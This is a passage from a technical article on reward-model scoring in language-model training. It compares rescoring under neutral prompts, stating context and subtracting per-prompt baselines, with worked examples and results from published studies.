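| Persona prompt P | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Plain prompt N | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| "Neutral" prompt Z | 0.2 | 1.0 |

When each answer is scored under its own prompt, the plain answer leads by 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3. In the first two rows, both answers average 1.5, which is also the overall mean, so both response effects are zero. The average is 1.35 under P and 1.65 under N, so the prompt effects are −0.15 and 0.15, and their difference accounts for the whole lead. Each answer gains 0.75 from matching its own prompt and loses 0.75 under the other one, so each wins by 1.5 under the prompt it was written for.

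The company could reasonably call this a tie. But when it rescores both answers under Z, the offset disappears and the plain answer leads by 0.8, a larger lead than before. The response effects over P and N are equal, so this lead comes only from how well the answers match Z, which resembles N. A neutral prompt that asked for something entertaining might have put the pirate answer ahead.

The response effects depend on which prompts are in the table. If Z is included as a third prompt, the pirate answer averages 1.07 and the plain answer 1.33, so the plain answer now has the larger response effect. The decomposition therefore gives an average over the prompts the developer chose, not a quality of the response alone. The prompt-free gap that Mao and colleagues calculate is also an average over chosen prompts.

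An average over prompts is still useful if the weights mean something. If P gets weight w and N gets weight 1 − w, the pirate's lead is

1.5w − 1.5(1 − w) = 3w − 1.5

Equal weights give a tie. If 80 percent of customers would ask for the persona, w is 0.8 and the pirate leads by 0.9.

Equal weights don't always give the prompts equal influence, because one prompt with a very large gap can dominate the average, as in Mao and colleagues' example. Averages over opposing prompts can also favour non-committal answers. In the single-word tests by Christian and colleagues, "depends" scored well as an answer for both the best and the worst thing ever.

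Averaging over many neutral prompts reduces only the part of the match effect that varies between them. Suppose twenty neutral prompts favour the plain answer by 0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between prompts. Averaging all twenty reduces the random part to about 0.09, but the plain answer still leads by about 0.8. Twenty short requests for a helpful reply probably all favour the plain answer, since none of them includes a request for pirate speech.

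Sometimes the company wants to measure the match itself, for instance to check whether the persona prompt changes the answers at all. It can subtract the two gaps:

[r(P, y_P) − r(P, y_N)] − [r(N, y_P) − r(N, y_N)] = 1.5 − (−1.5) = 3.0

Both prompt effects and response effects cancel here. *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* proposes a related contrast that needs no trained reward model. It compares the probabilities a language model assigns to the same text under an encouraging prompt and a discouraging one, and uses the difference as a sign of quality.

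### What a generic instruction did to released models

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored the HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 responses with one fixed instruction in place of every prompt. They list three versions of the instruction ("Please respond.", "Write something." and an empty prompt) but give only one figure per model and don't compare the versions. All the results below come from their preprint. Their test is an extreme case because the instruction replaced the whole request, so a company that removed only a persona would lose less.

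Scores still clustered by original prompt when every response was scored under the same generic instruction. On HelpSteer2, the between-prompt share for the six main models was 0.44 to 0.59 under the generic instruction, compared with 0.34 to 0.64 under the original prompts. URM's share rose from 0.34 to 0.59. For two Claude models used as judges, the share changed by at most 0.06 on either dataset.

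With a single prompt, the prompt effect is the same for every response, so the remaining clustering of scores by question must come from the responses. Answers to the same question share a topic and often a length and format. Four answers about tax law may all be dense paragraphs with section numbers, and if the reward model gives such text a low score after "Please respond.", all four will score low.

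It would be a mistake to conclude from the similar shares that the original prompts had little influence. On HelpSteer, the scores clustered about as much as before, but different prompts were now at the top:

| Model | Share under generic instruction | Correlation of prompt means, original and generic | Slope on human rating, original | Slope on human rating, generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3, 8B) | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.39 | −0.02 |
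| Skywork v0.2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.34 | −0.13 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| ArmoRM | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| URM | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.41 | −0.19 |
| DPA | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.21 |

The correlation column compares each prompt's average score before and after the change. For URM it is 0.01, so prompts whose answers scored well with the real question were no more likely than others to score well under the generic instruction. Only Tulu 3 kept much of the original order. This fits its small wrong-prompt penalty, since both suggest that its scores depend less on the prompt.

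The new order was also only weakly related to quality, if at all. On HelpSteer, the correlation between a model's average score for a prompt and the average human rating was 0.40 to 0.58 with the original prompts, but −0.03 to 0.15 with the generic instruction.

Scoring under the generic instruction worsened even comparisons among responses to the same prompt, which needed no correction because an offset can't affect them. The slopes in the table measure how many standard deviations the score rises when the human rating rises by one standard deviation among responses to one prompt. With the original prompts, all six slopes were between 0.34 and 0.54. Under the generic instruction, they fell to 0.21 or less, and those for URM and Skywork v0.2 were clearly negative, so these two models tended to give lower scores to the responses that people rated higher.

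The preprint doesn't explain the negative slopes. One possible reason is that a good answer to a detailed question is also detailed, so it looks more out of place after "Please respond." than a vague answer does. The loss was smaller on HelpSteer2, where the slopes stayed positive for all six models, at 0.07 to 0.23.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested whether a response's score reflects the quality of other answers to the same prompt. They predicted each HelpSteer score from the human ratings of the response itself and of another response to the same prompt. With the original prompts, a higher rating for the other response was associated with a higher score in all six models, by 0.11 to 0.16 standard deviations, so the scores partly reflected the general quality of each prompt's answers. Under the generic instruction, this association nearly disappeared, at −0.02 to 0.08.

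These losses are less surprising given that the match effect was 4 to 18 times the response effect in the statistical model described earlier. (The preprint doesn't specify the unit of this ratio.) Rescoring under a neutral prompt thus discards the largest part of the score, including most of the evidence that the response did what the prompt asked, and keeps a small part.

Every response also needs exactly the same neutral prompt. Swapping one wrong prompt for another moved a score about as much as changing the response did, so scoring half the responses after one bland instruction and half after another could add a difference between the two halves as large as the differences between responses.

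### What the text of a response still carries

Some properties of a response, such as fluency, internal contradictions and broken formatting, are visible without its prompt. Many solutions to mathematics problems also restate the question, which is probably why the reward models that Xu and colleagues tested stayed useful after the question was removed. Scoring responses like these under a generic instruction may be enough to find the worst ones.

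Under a neutral prompt, the reward model can't check anything that depends on the original request. For example, it can't check "Your parcel will arrive on Tuesday" against the tracking details. It also can't check whether a refusal is appropriate or whether the customer asked for a one-line answer. A response that repeats the question keeps some of its context, so "To return a parcel that you bought in March, first print a label" probably scores higher than "Yes, until 14 June", even if the short answer is better.

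Prompt length can still affect scores through the response when the prompt is neutral. In the Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tests on single-question HelpSteer2 prompts, all seventeen models gave lower average scores to answers to longer prompts than to answers to shorter ones. When a generic instruction replaced the original prompts, the gap grew for twelve of the models. It reached 0.56 standard deviations for one small Skywork model, although human ratings of the two groups differed by only 0.05. Each gap is uncertain by about ±0.15 to 0.2, so some of the increases may be noise, but the neutral prompt clearly didn't make the two groups of answers comparable.

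The text of a response can contain more information about its prompt than the score shows. For three models, the researchers trained a simple predictor on the network's last internal state after it had read each response under the generic instruction. The predictor explained 38, 40 and 65 percent of the variation in the average scores that each prompt's responses received under the original prompt, so the states evidently contained a good deal of information about the missing prompt. The final score is only one weighted sum of that state, and it ranked the prompts differently under the generic instruction.

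### Unfamiliar inputs

Reward models are trained on requests that people might plausibly send. The prompt "Please respond." followed by a three-hundred-word response on mortgage law is unlike most of that training data, and an empty prompt is even less typical. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski acknowledge that their fixed instruction may shift the inputs away from what the models were trained on. Some of the lost agreement with human ratings could therefore come from the models behaving erratically on unusual inputs, and a more natural neutral prompt might work better.

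A language-model judge's output sometimes shows that something is wrong. The judges in the preprint should put nearly all their probability on the digits 1 to 5. With the original HelpSteer prompts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge put less than 90 percent of its probability on those digits for 8.2 percent of responses. With random other prompts, that share rose to 23.9 percent. For a Qwen judge of similar size, it barely changed, from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. A reward model's output has no such sign, because its linear head returns an ordinary-looking number for any text.

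Responses that make no sense without their prompt are a harder problem, because removing the prompt can create a new shift shared by responses to the same prompt. For example, two replies to a long conversation might be "Done, I moved it to Friday" and "I've changed it to Friday for you". Both look empty without the conversation, so they lose points, while two self-contained replies to another conversation lose little. The scores then differ between the conversations because the replies depend on context to different degrees, not because of quality.

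The experiment with multi-turn conversations may show this effect. When the researchers kept only the last user turn, the between-prompt share rose for fourteen of the seventeen models, from 0.45 to 0.71 for URM and from 0.40 to 0.69 for NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model. It fell for the other three, including DPA (from 0.82 to 0.60). One would expect the share to rise if replies to context-heavy conversations lost points together, although the preprint doesn't test this explanation.

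In practice, a neutral prompt should leave out as little as possible. It can include the customer's request, the earlier turns and any documents, provided they are the same for every version. If one version's system prompt contained the company's returns policy, the neutral prompt should include the policy too. Otherwise, when a correct answer quotes the policy, the quote will look invented.

### Stating the context instead of removing it

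Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, give a reason to doubt that a prompt without context can be neutral. They argue that a prompt only partly specifies what the user wants. The better answer to a technical question can depend on the user's education, and the better answer to a medical question on whether the user is a doctor. They suggest that perhaps most judgements about pairs of responses are what the economist Amartya Sen calls "non-basic" value judgements, which aren't meant to hold in all circumstances. They also connect missing context to the low agreement between annotators, which can be only about 65 percent.

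On this view, a reward model's score depends on an assumed context even when the prompt gives none. Annotators judged the training pairs with some audience in mind, and training may have built their assumptions into the reward model. A score under a bare request then reflects an unstated audience.

Pitis and colleagues define the value of a response to an ambiguous request as an average over the contexts z that could lie behind it:

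u(x, y) = Σ p(z | x) · u((x, z), y)

The weight p(z | x) is the probability of context z given the request. This is the same weighted average as in the pirate example, where each kind of customer is weighted by how common it is.

A reward model given only the bare request may not return this average. Pitis and colleagues cite a result that ordinary Bradley–Terry training combines hidden contexts by the Borda rule, which counts how often people choose a response over the alternatives. Suppose 60 percent of customers prefer the plain answer by 2 points and 40 percent prefer the pirate answer by 6. The average favours the pirate answer by 1.2 points. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, people would choose the plain answer in about 53 percent of comparisons, so a model trained on those choices without the context would score the plain answer higher.

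They also prove a bound on the error that comes from using the wrong context. Let Δ_c be the true gap in value between two responses in the intended context c, and write Δ̂ for the model's estimate of a gap. If the model uses a guessed context ĉ instead of c, then

|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The first term on the right is the model's error in the right context, and the second is the change in its score gap when the context is wrong. If the customers in the pirate example wanted the persona, P is the right context. The model's gap in the pirate's favour is 1.5 under P and −0.8 under Z, a change of 2.3 points, so even a model that is perfectly accurate under P would be off by that much under Z.

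Stating the context helps only if the model's scores depend on it. To test this, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which the same two responses appear with two contexts that reverse the preference. One request is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The essay should cover nutritional facts and history in one context, and the economic impact on the food industry in the other. The preferences of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model matched the labels 51.0 percent of the time without the context, which is about chance, and 86.7 percent of the time with it. A model of the same size, trained further to use the context, reached 98.5 percent.

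GPT-4 Turbo wrote these examples, and the researchers say the method makes the right choice rather easy once the context is known. On another benchmark, Multifaceted Bench, adding the context raised the ordinary Mistral model's agreement from 51.6 to only 67.9 percent, while the specially trained model reached 78.7 percent. So existing reward models can use a stated context but often don't give it enough weight.

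The parcel company could therefore use a neutral prompt that names a reader and a purpose, such as "A customer wants to return a parcel and needs clear steps. The tone doesn't matter." This prompt may still favour one version, but its assumptions are written down, so a colleague who thinks tone does matter can object and propose a different prompt. The company could also infer the context from examples of a user's preferences instead of guessing it. Pitis and colleagues found that 16 to 32 examples are enough to infer a user profile well, and that a single profile can serve for many different requests.

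### A procedure for rescoring

1. **Write down the question.** It should name the reader and what that reader asked for. "Which system prompt gives better answers?" is too vague to determine a scoring prompt. "Which answer would a customer with no interest in pirates find more useful?" points to the request plus a stated context. If the question is whether each version followed its own instructions, rescoring under a neutral prompt can't answer it.

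2. **Write several neutral prompts that differ in substance.** Five versions of "Please help the customer" are nearly one prompt. Agreement between near-synonyms, such as "greatest" and "best" in Christian and colleagues' tests, is to be expected and proves little. A better set would vary the reader's expertise, the tone and the amount of detail requested, within the limits of the question.

3. **Check each prompt for a bias toward one version.** Zhou and Li used a language model to rate their benchmark prompts from 1 to 10 on, among other things, how effectively each one favoured its intended response. The same rating can serve the opposite purpose here. If a reader who sees the neutral prompt and both answers can easily tell which version it suits, the prompt needs rewriting.

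4. **Compare the verdicts.** For each neutral prompt, calculate the average gap between the versions over the same set of requests, with an uncertainty interval. Suppose the plain version leads by 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 under four prompts and trails by 0.4 under a fifth that asks for a friendly tone. The fair conclusion is that the plain version wins unless friendliness matters, and the average of 0.44 would hide that.

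5. **Test the scores against people.** Raters should see the same request and context that the question specifies, without the system prompts, and choose between the two answers. With 100 pairs, the share on which a scoring method agrees with the raters is uncertain by up to 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between neutral prompts need several hundred. A strong language-model judge is cheaper but imperfect. The 70-billion-parameter judge in the preprint agreed with human ratings on 78 percent of 252 pairs, and it may be sensitive to the wording of the neutral prompt too.

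6. **Report the own-prompt scores as well.** If a version leads both with its own prompt and under every neutral prompt, the choice of prompt matters little to the conclusion. If the results disagree, scoring a sample of requests under all the system prompts shows whether the cause is an offset or a match effect. An offset moves both answers together when the prompt changes, while a match effect changes the gap between them.

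The human comparison in step 5 matters most when the responses answer different requests. The only prompt they can share is then a generic one, as in the tests where the correlations with human ratings nearly vanished. If no neutral prompt produces scores that agree with the human ratings better than the own-prompt scores do, the developer should score each response under its own prompt and correct for the offset another way, such as by subtracting a baseline for each prompt.

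## Subtracting a baseline for each prompt

Reference centring corrects for the offset while still scoring each response with its own prompt. The developer collects other responses to the same prompt, called references, scores them with the same reward model, and subtracts their mean score from the score of the response being judged. This cancels the offset, but the resulting score is relative to the references. A centred score of 0.8 means that the response scored 0.8 higher than the average reference, so the response may still be bad if the references were bad.

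This loss of information can be costly: as noted earlier, centring made pooled selection worse on HelpSteer.

### What the subtraction removes

For m references y′₁ to y′ₘ, the baseline and the centred score are

b(x) = [r(x, y′₁) + … + r(x, y′ₘ)] / m

centred score = r(x, y) − b(x)

Take prompts A and B from the earlier example, after the shift that added 2 to every B score, and give each prompt three invented references:

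| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the responses | 1.0, 0.2, −0.5 | 2.8, 2.1, 1.1 |
| Scores of the references | 0.4, 0.2, 0.0 | 2.2, 1.9, 1.6 |
| Baseline | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Centred scores | 0.8, 0.0, −0.7 | 0.9, 0.2, −0.8 |

The top two responses by raw score were both to prompt B, but the top two by centred score were the best response to each prompt. Without the shift, B's baseline would have been −0.1 and its centred scores would have been the same.

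This is the right result if the extra 2 points were an error. But if B was an easy question and its answers deserved the extra points, the references would be good too. The subtraction would still remove the 2 points, and a mediocre answer to A would end up almost level with an excellent answer to B. In terms of the earlier four-part sum, the baseline contains the prompt effect c(x) plus the average response and match effects of the references, so subtracting it removes c(x) but brings those averages into the score.

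Centred averages can still depend on the mix of prompts. Suppose two equally good assistants both score 1.0 above the references on poems and 0.2 above them on tax questions, because the model that wrote the references is bad at poems. If poems make up 80 percent of the first assistant's prompts and 50 percent of the second's, and the rest are tax questions, their centred averages are 0.84 and 0.60.

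Centring is also a poor way to compare system prompts, because the result depends on which answers are used as references. In the pirate example, the pirate answer scored 2.1 under the persona prompt and 0.9 under the plain one, while the plain answer scored 0.6 and 2.4. If the plain answer is the only reference, the pirate version gets 2.1 − 0.6 = 1.5 and the plain version gets 0. Using the pirate answer instead reverses these results. If each version's scores are centred on its own answers, both averages will be close to zero however good either version is.

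### Choosing the references

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated twelve references for each HelpSteer prompt, six with Qwen3-1.7B and six with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and kept them all. This required 4,536 extra responses to centre the scores of 1,512. The references had a median length of 145 words for Qwen and 169 for Llama, compared with 60 for the responses under test. A reward model that favours length would score such references highly and so raise the baseline, perhaps more on prompts that invite long answers. References that resemble the responses under test are therefore safer.

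Using more references makes the baseline less noisy. If the reference scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the error in their mean has a standard deviation of 1 with one reference, 0.5 with four and 0.29 with twelve. All the responses to the prompt share this error, so it acts like a new, random offset.

A cheaper option is to use the other responses already in the collection. The leave-one-out mean for a response is the mean score of all the other responses to its prompt. (Including the response itself would let a high score raise its own baseline.) With n responses to a prompt and r̄ their mean score, the result is

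r(x, yᵢ) − mean of the others = n/(n − 1) · (r(x, yᵢ) − r̄)

The ranking within the prompt stays the same, but the differences grow by a factor of n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two responses and 1.33 for four. Prompts with few responses therefore get more extreme centred scores, which matters if the collection has two responses to some prompts and ten to others. The centred scores for each prompt also add up to zero, so every prompt has the same average.

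In the preprint, leave-one-out centring on HelpSteer lowered the mean helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.19 to 0.30 points when the baseline was one other response, 0.14 to 0.23 with two and 0.14 to 0.21 with three. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of other responses gives a loss of 0.10 to 0.17 points, so noise in the baseline explains only part of the loss.

Shrinkage reduces the effect of noise by moving each baseline toward μ, the average baseline over all prompts:

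shrunken baseline = μ + B · (b(x) − μ), where B = τ² / (τ² + s²/m)

τ² is the variance of the true baselines between prompts, and s² is the variance among references to one prompt. If τ² is 4 and s² is 2, B is 0.67 with one reference and 0.96 with twelve. Shrinkage therefore helps mainly when there are few references. With the twelve references in the preprint, B was 0.96 to 0.98, and the selected responses still lost 0.04 to 0.31 points of helpfulness. Shrinkage can't recover real differences in quality between prompts, because it treats only the noise in b(x) as error.

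A within-prompt quantile replaces the score with the fraction of references that the response beats. Unlike subtraction, this also removes differences in how widely scores spread on different prompts. With twelve references there are only thirteen possible values, so many responses tie at the top, and a response that narrowly beats all the references gets the same value as one that beats them by a wide margin. Fitting a normal distribution to the reference scores can avoid these ties. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes a method for combining several rewards that does this and uses the 85th percentile of the fitted distribution as its reference point. That is about one standard deviation above the mean, so a response has to be clearly better than a typical reference to exceed it.

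### Baselines in reinforcement learning

Subtracting a baseline is standard in reinforcement learning, where it has a different purpose. In the simplest algorithms, the training step for a sampled response is proportional to

(r(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The second factor is the direction that makes the response more likely. Its average over responses sampled from π is zero, so a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled response leaves the average step unchanged, but it can make individual steps much less noisy. With raw scores of 2.8 and 1.1 for two responses to prompt B, each step makes its own response more likely, and only the difference in step size favours the better one. With centred scores of 0.9 and −0.8, training raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one.

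Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) based their method on this subtraction in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*. Before reinforcement learning starts, the initial language model generates k responses to each training prompt and the reward model scores them. During training, the reward for each new response is its score minus the mean of those k scores. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* describes a method by Ahmadian and colleagues that instead samples several responses at each step and subtracts from each score the mean of the others (the leave-one-out mean).

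Shen and colleagues tested contrastive rewards with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on chat, summarisation and safety data. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers, and three people judged the cases where its verdict was a tie or changed when the answers swapped places. Against ordinary reinforcement learning, contrastive rewards had a win rate 6 to 28 percentage points higher than their loss rate. With GPT-4 alone, the difference was 7 to 27 points. The exact margins may be unreliable, because one row of the results adds up to 103 percent and two different comparisons have identical figures.

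They argue that the method reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. Their proof assumes rewards are either 0 or 1. If the reward model wrongly accepts a bad response with probability e₀ and wrongly rejects a good one with probability e₁, the expected contrastive reward contains the factor 1 − e₀ − e₁. This factor is 0.8 when both error rates are 0.1, but only 0.2 when both are 0.4. However, the raw reward already has this property, because good responses average 1 − e₁ and bad ones average e₀, a gap of 1 − e₀ − e₁.

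Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the best policy under a fixed KL penalty, as shown earlier, so the gains must come from the training process. The baseline may help by reducing noise. It may also help because Shen and colleagues divide rewards by their running standard deviation. Removing differences between prompts can lower that standard deviation, so the division would enlarge the differences within each prompt. Those differences would then count for more against the KL penalty, and that would change the best policy.

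### Predicting the baseline from the prompt

Generating references for every new prompt takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict their mean score from the prompt alone. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is possible in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*. They took 1,000 prompts each from general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding. Five Llama and Gemma models wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and the researchers averaged the scores from a reward model. They then fitted a linear model on half of the prompts to predict this average from an embedding of the prompt, a list of 1,024 numbers that summarises its meaning.

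On the other half, the predictions explained 46 to 59 percent of the variance in average scores from OpenAssistant's reward model, depending on which language model wrote the responses. They also explained 19 to 50 percent within single categories, so the predictions captured more than differences between categories.

Bradley–Terry training doesn't guarantee that this would work. Hasanaliyev and colleagues note that the expected score includes the arbitrary offset, so it may not be learnable even in principle. They suggest that reward models may end up on a common scale because their training data contain many prompts with only a few responses each, or because some responses, such as refusals, get low scores whatever the prompt. They describe both ideas as speculation.

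Such a prediction is a much less precise baseline than actual references. If the true baselines have a standard deviation of 2 and the predictor explains half of their variance, subtracting the predictions leaves a standard deviation of 1.4. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski explained only 7 to 31 percent of the variance with a similar predictor on HelpSteer2. They had just two responses per prompt, however, so their averages were noisier and the figures aren't directly comparable.

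Hasanaliyev and colleagues use the prediction for routing (choosing which language model should answer a prompt) rather than for centring. They train a separate predictor for each language model and compare the predictions for the same prompt, so the offset cancels. This did better than sending every prompt to the language model with the best average in the prompt's category. The offset wouldn't cancel if an operator used a single predictor and sent a prompt to a stronger model whenever the predicted score fell below a fixed threshold.

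### Prompt Bias Calibration

Wang and colleagues, in the paper on prompt-template bias, train the reward model to estimate its own baseline. Their concern, as described earlier, is that a reward model may attach a high level to the format that responses to a prompt usually have. They write the score as

r(x, y) = r′(x, y) + C(x, ȳ)

where r′ is the score without the bias and ȳ stands for an average response to x, with the features that such responses share. If the responses to a prompt are diverse enough to share nothing, C reduces to an ordinary prompt offset.

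Their method, Prompt Bias Calibration, adds a second linear head to the network. The usual head reads the vector at the last token of the response, while the new one reads the vector at the last token of the prompt and returns an estimate of C. Training adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

total loss = Bradley–Terry loss + η · [(r(x, chosen) − C)² + (r(x, rejected) − C)²]

The penalty pulls C toward the mean score of the two responses. During reinforcement learning, the language model's reward is r(x, y) − C. Computing C takes almost no extra work, since the network has to process the prompt anyway.

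The penalty makes the offset predictable from the prompt, so that it can be subtracted. The training still doesn't limit the offset's size, because adding 5 to both scores and to C leaves the total loss unchanged.

The earlier example of an advertising phrase about healthy eating comes from a set of five responses in different formats:

| Response | Ordinary training | Prompt Bias Calibration |
|---|---|---|
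| Technology article | −3.01 | −5.76 |
| Advertisement | −3.15 | −4.19 |
| Personal reflection | −7.50 | −6.83 |
| Diary-style record | −7.88 | −6.52 |
| Poem | −8.50 | −5.92 |

The new model reverses the order of the technology article and the advertisement. This change must come from the changed training, because the subtraction can't reorder responses to the same prompt. The vector at the end of the prompt is the same for every response, and so is C, so C cancels from the difference between any two scores, like any other prompt offset. For the same reason, the subtraction can't remove the fault that worries Wang and colleagues most, a bonus for one format over another under the same prompt.

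It isn't clear from the loss how the new training would remove such a bonus. When C equals the mean of the two scores, the penalty is half the squared gap between them, so it discourages large gaps. With Wang and colleagues' setting of η = 0.05, the loss for a pair is smallest at a gap of about 2.1, whereas the plain Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The range of scores in the example does shrink, from 5.5 to 2.6 points. But both responses in a training pair usually have the requested format, so penalising the gap between their scores doesn't directly penalise the format.

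Chance is another explanation. The original lead of 0.14 corresponds to a predicted preference of only 53 percent, and retraining a network can easily reverse such a close pair. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments, small models trained repeatedly with identical settings disagreed about how to order 15 to 19 percent of the pairs within a prompt. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, where the user wants a journal entry about stargazing, the ordinary model ranks a technology article last of five, so any bonus it gives that format isn't strong enough to win on every prompt.

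Their main results are mixed. They trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B, then used each one to train a language model. The joint version in the last column also corrects for response length, with separate heads for quality and length:

| Test | Ordinary | Prompt Bias Calibration | Joint version |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Language model after training* | | | |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43.82 | 43.84 | 45.94 |
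| DROP (reading) | 29.53 | 31.61 | 31.57 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 31.65 | 30.99 | 32.04 |
| TruthfulQA | 36.57 | 38.50 | 38.75 |
| MT-Bench | 3.09 | 2.98 | 3.67 |
| *Reward model accuracy* | | | |
| Chat | 89.66 | 73.97 | 88.24 |
| Chat Hard | 41.89 | 34.43 | 45.39 |
| Safety | 31.34 | 34.40 | 28.69 |
| Reasoning | 52.16 | 55.35 | 51.30 |

On its own, the method improved reading and truthfulness scores but lowered the MT-Bench grade and cut the reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat by almost 16 points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints make the reward model less accurate. The joint version does better, but part of its gain may come from the length correction. Adding Prompt Bias Calibration to ODIN, an existing length correction, is a fairer test. This raised MMLU from 42.29 to 45.56, DROP from 29.82 to 32.04 and MT-Bench from 3.12 to 3.21, although BIG-Bench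 Hard fell slightly.

These were weak reward models by current standards. The ordinary one scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing on two of the four accuracy tests, so the results may not carry over to stronger models.

### What centring did to selected responses

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether centring helps pooled selection. They kept the top 30 percent of responses by raw score and again by centred score, then compared the quality of the two sets. The results come from their preprint alone. IFEval had six references per prompt and the other datasets had twelve:

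| Model | Selections replaced, HelpSteer | Helpfulness (0 to 4), HelpSteer | Key facts included (0 to 1), RoSE | Instructions followed (0 to 1), IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3, 8B) | 50% | −0.333 | −0.025 | −0.096 |
| Skywork v0.2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 50% | −0.264 | −0.052 | −0.087 |
| Tulu 3 | 38% | −0.148 | −0.007 | −0.095 |
| ArmoRM | 28% | −0.128 | +0.003 | −0.059 |
| URM | 31% | −0.150 | −0.024 | −0.101 |
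| DPA | 23% | −0.066 | −0.009 | −0.107 |

On HelpSteer, centring replaced 23 to 50 percent of the selected responses and lowered the mean helpfulness of the selection by 0.07 to 0.33 points. All six uncertainty intervals for this change were below zero. The new responses had mean ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for the ones they replaced. For Skywork-V2, centring replaced half of the selection with responses rated 0.66 points lower on average, which accounts for the loss of 0.33.

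Responses selected at random would have a mean rating of 2.83, compared with 3.20 to 3.33 for those selected by raw score. Centring therefore removed about three quarters of Skywork-V2's advantage over random selection, but only about a seventh of DPA's. The loss appeared at every share of responses the researchers tried keeping, from 10 to 70 percent. Centring the scores of two Claude models used as judges also lowered the ratings of the selected responses, by 0.10 and 0.22 points.

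Since centring leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged, it can affect only how many responses come from each prompt. Of the 454 selected responses, 29 to 102 fewer came from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers, and 28 to 91 more came from the third with the worst. The number taken from each prompt was already the models' main weakness. With raw scores, a perfect choice of these numbers would have raised mean helpfulness by 0.36 to 0.48 points, while also perfecting the order within prompts would have added only about 0.04 to 0.06. (Both figures treat the ratings as exact, so they overstate what any real method could gain.)

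On IFEval, all six responses passed the strict checks on 218 of the 541 prompts, and all six failed on 54. Centring ranks a wrong response to one of the 54 above a correct response to one of the 218 if the wrong one scores above its references and the correct one scores below its own. Centring lowered the pass rate of the selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points for every model.

The effect was weaker on RoSE, where the intervals for Tulu 3 and ArmoRM included zero. The three datasets differ in subject, source of responses and measure of quality, so it's hard to say why.

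The size of the loss also depends on who wrote the references. These are the changes in helpfulness on HelpSteer with six references from a single language model:

| Model | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3, 8B) | −0.36 | −0.29 | −0.26 |
| Skywork v0.2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | −0.35 | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| Tulu 3 | −0.19 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| ArmoRM | −0.19 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
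| URM | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| DPA | −0.11 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

No generator produced a gain, but for URM the loss was almost three times as large with references from Qwen as with references from Phi. Anyone who reports centred scores therefore has to name the reference generator and its sampling settings, because readers can't reproduce or interpret the numbers without them.

### Whether the loss matters for training

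The selected responses have lower ratings but may not be worse training data, because centring keeps more responses to hard prompts, and a language model might learn more from those. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by selecting 30 percent of a training pool with raw scores and 30 percent with centred scores. The two sets shared slightly less than half of their examples. The researchers then used DPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each set, once by updating all its weights and once by updating only a small number of added weights, which takes less compute.

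Neither language-model judge preferred one resulting model over the other. Both win rates were 51 percent, with intervals of 49 to 54 percent and 49 to 52 percent. But the trained models also won only 50 to 51 percent of comparisons with the model they started from. If training on either set had almost no visible effect, the comparison could hardly show which set was better. The judges were also unreliable. When the answers swapped places, one judge gave the same verdict on only 22 to 27 percent of the prompts, and the other on 8 to 12 percent. The test therefore doesn't show whether either way of selecting data is better.

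### When to subtract

Centring is appropriate when the question is relative, such as which answers most improve on what a standard assistant would have written. To test this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski centred the human ratings as they had the scores, subtracting the mean rating of the other responses to the prompt. On HelpSteer, centred scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 to 0.56 with these relative ratings, compared with 0.22 to 0.31 for raw scores. Raw scores correlated better with the original ratings, at 0.39 to 0.54 compared with 0.31 to 0.40 for centred scores.

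The difference between relative and absolute quality matters even when average human ratings hardly vary between prompts. On HelpSteer2, which has two responses per prompt, 21 to 27 percent of the responses selected by raw score were rated lower than the other response to the same prompt. Centring reduced this share to 10 to 18 percent, but the mean rating of the selected responses fell by 0.01 to 0.24 points. A large gap between two responses can mean that the better one is excellent or only that the other is terrible.

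A developer who wants good answers in absolute terms, for a data filter or for a threshold that decides what users see, should start from the raw scores and subtract a baseline only if ratings support it. One way to find out is to fit

predicted rating = a + b₁ · (r(x, y) − b(x)) + b₂ · b(x)

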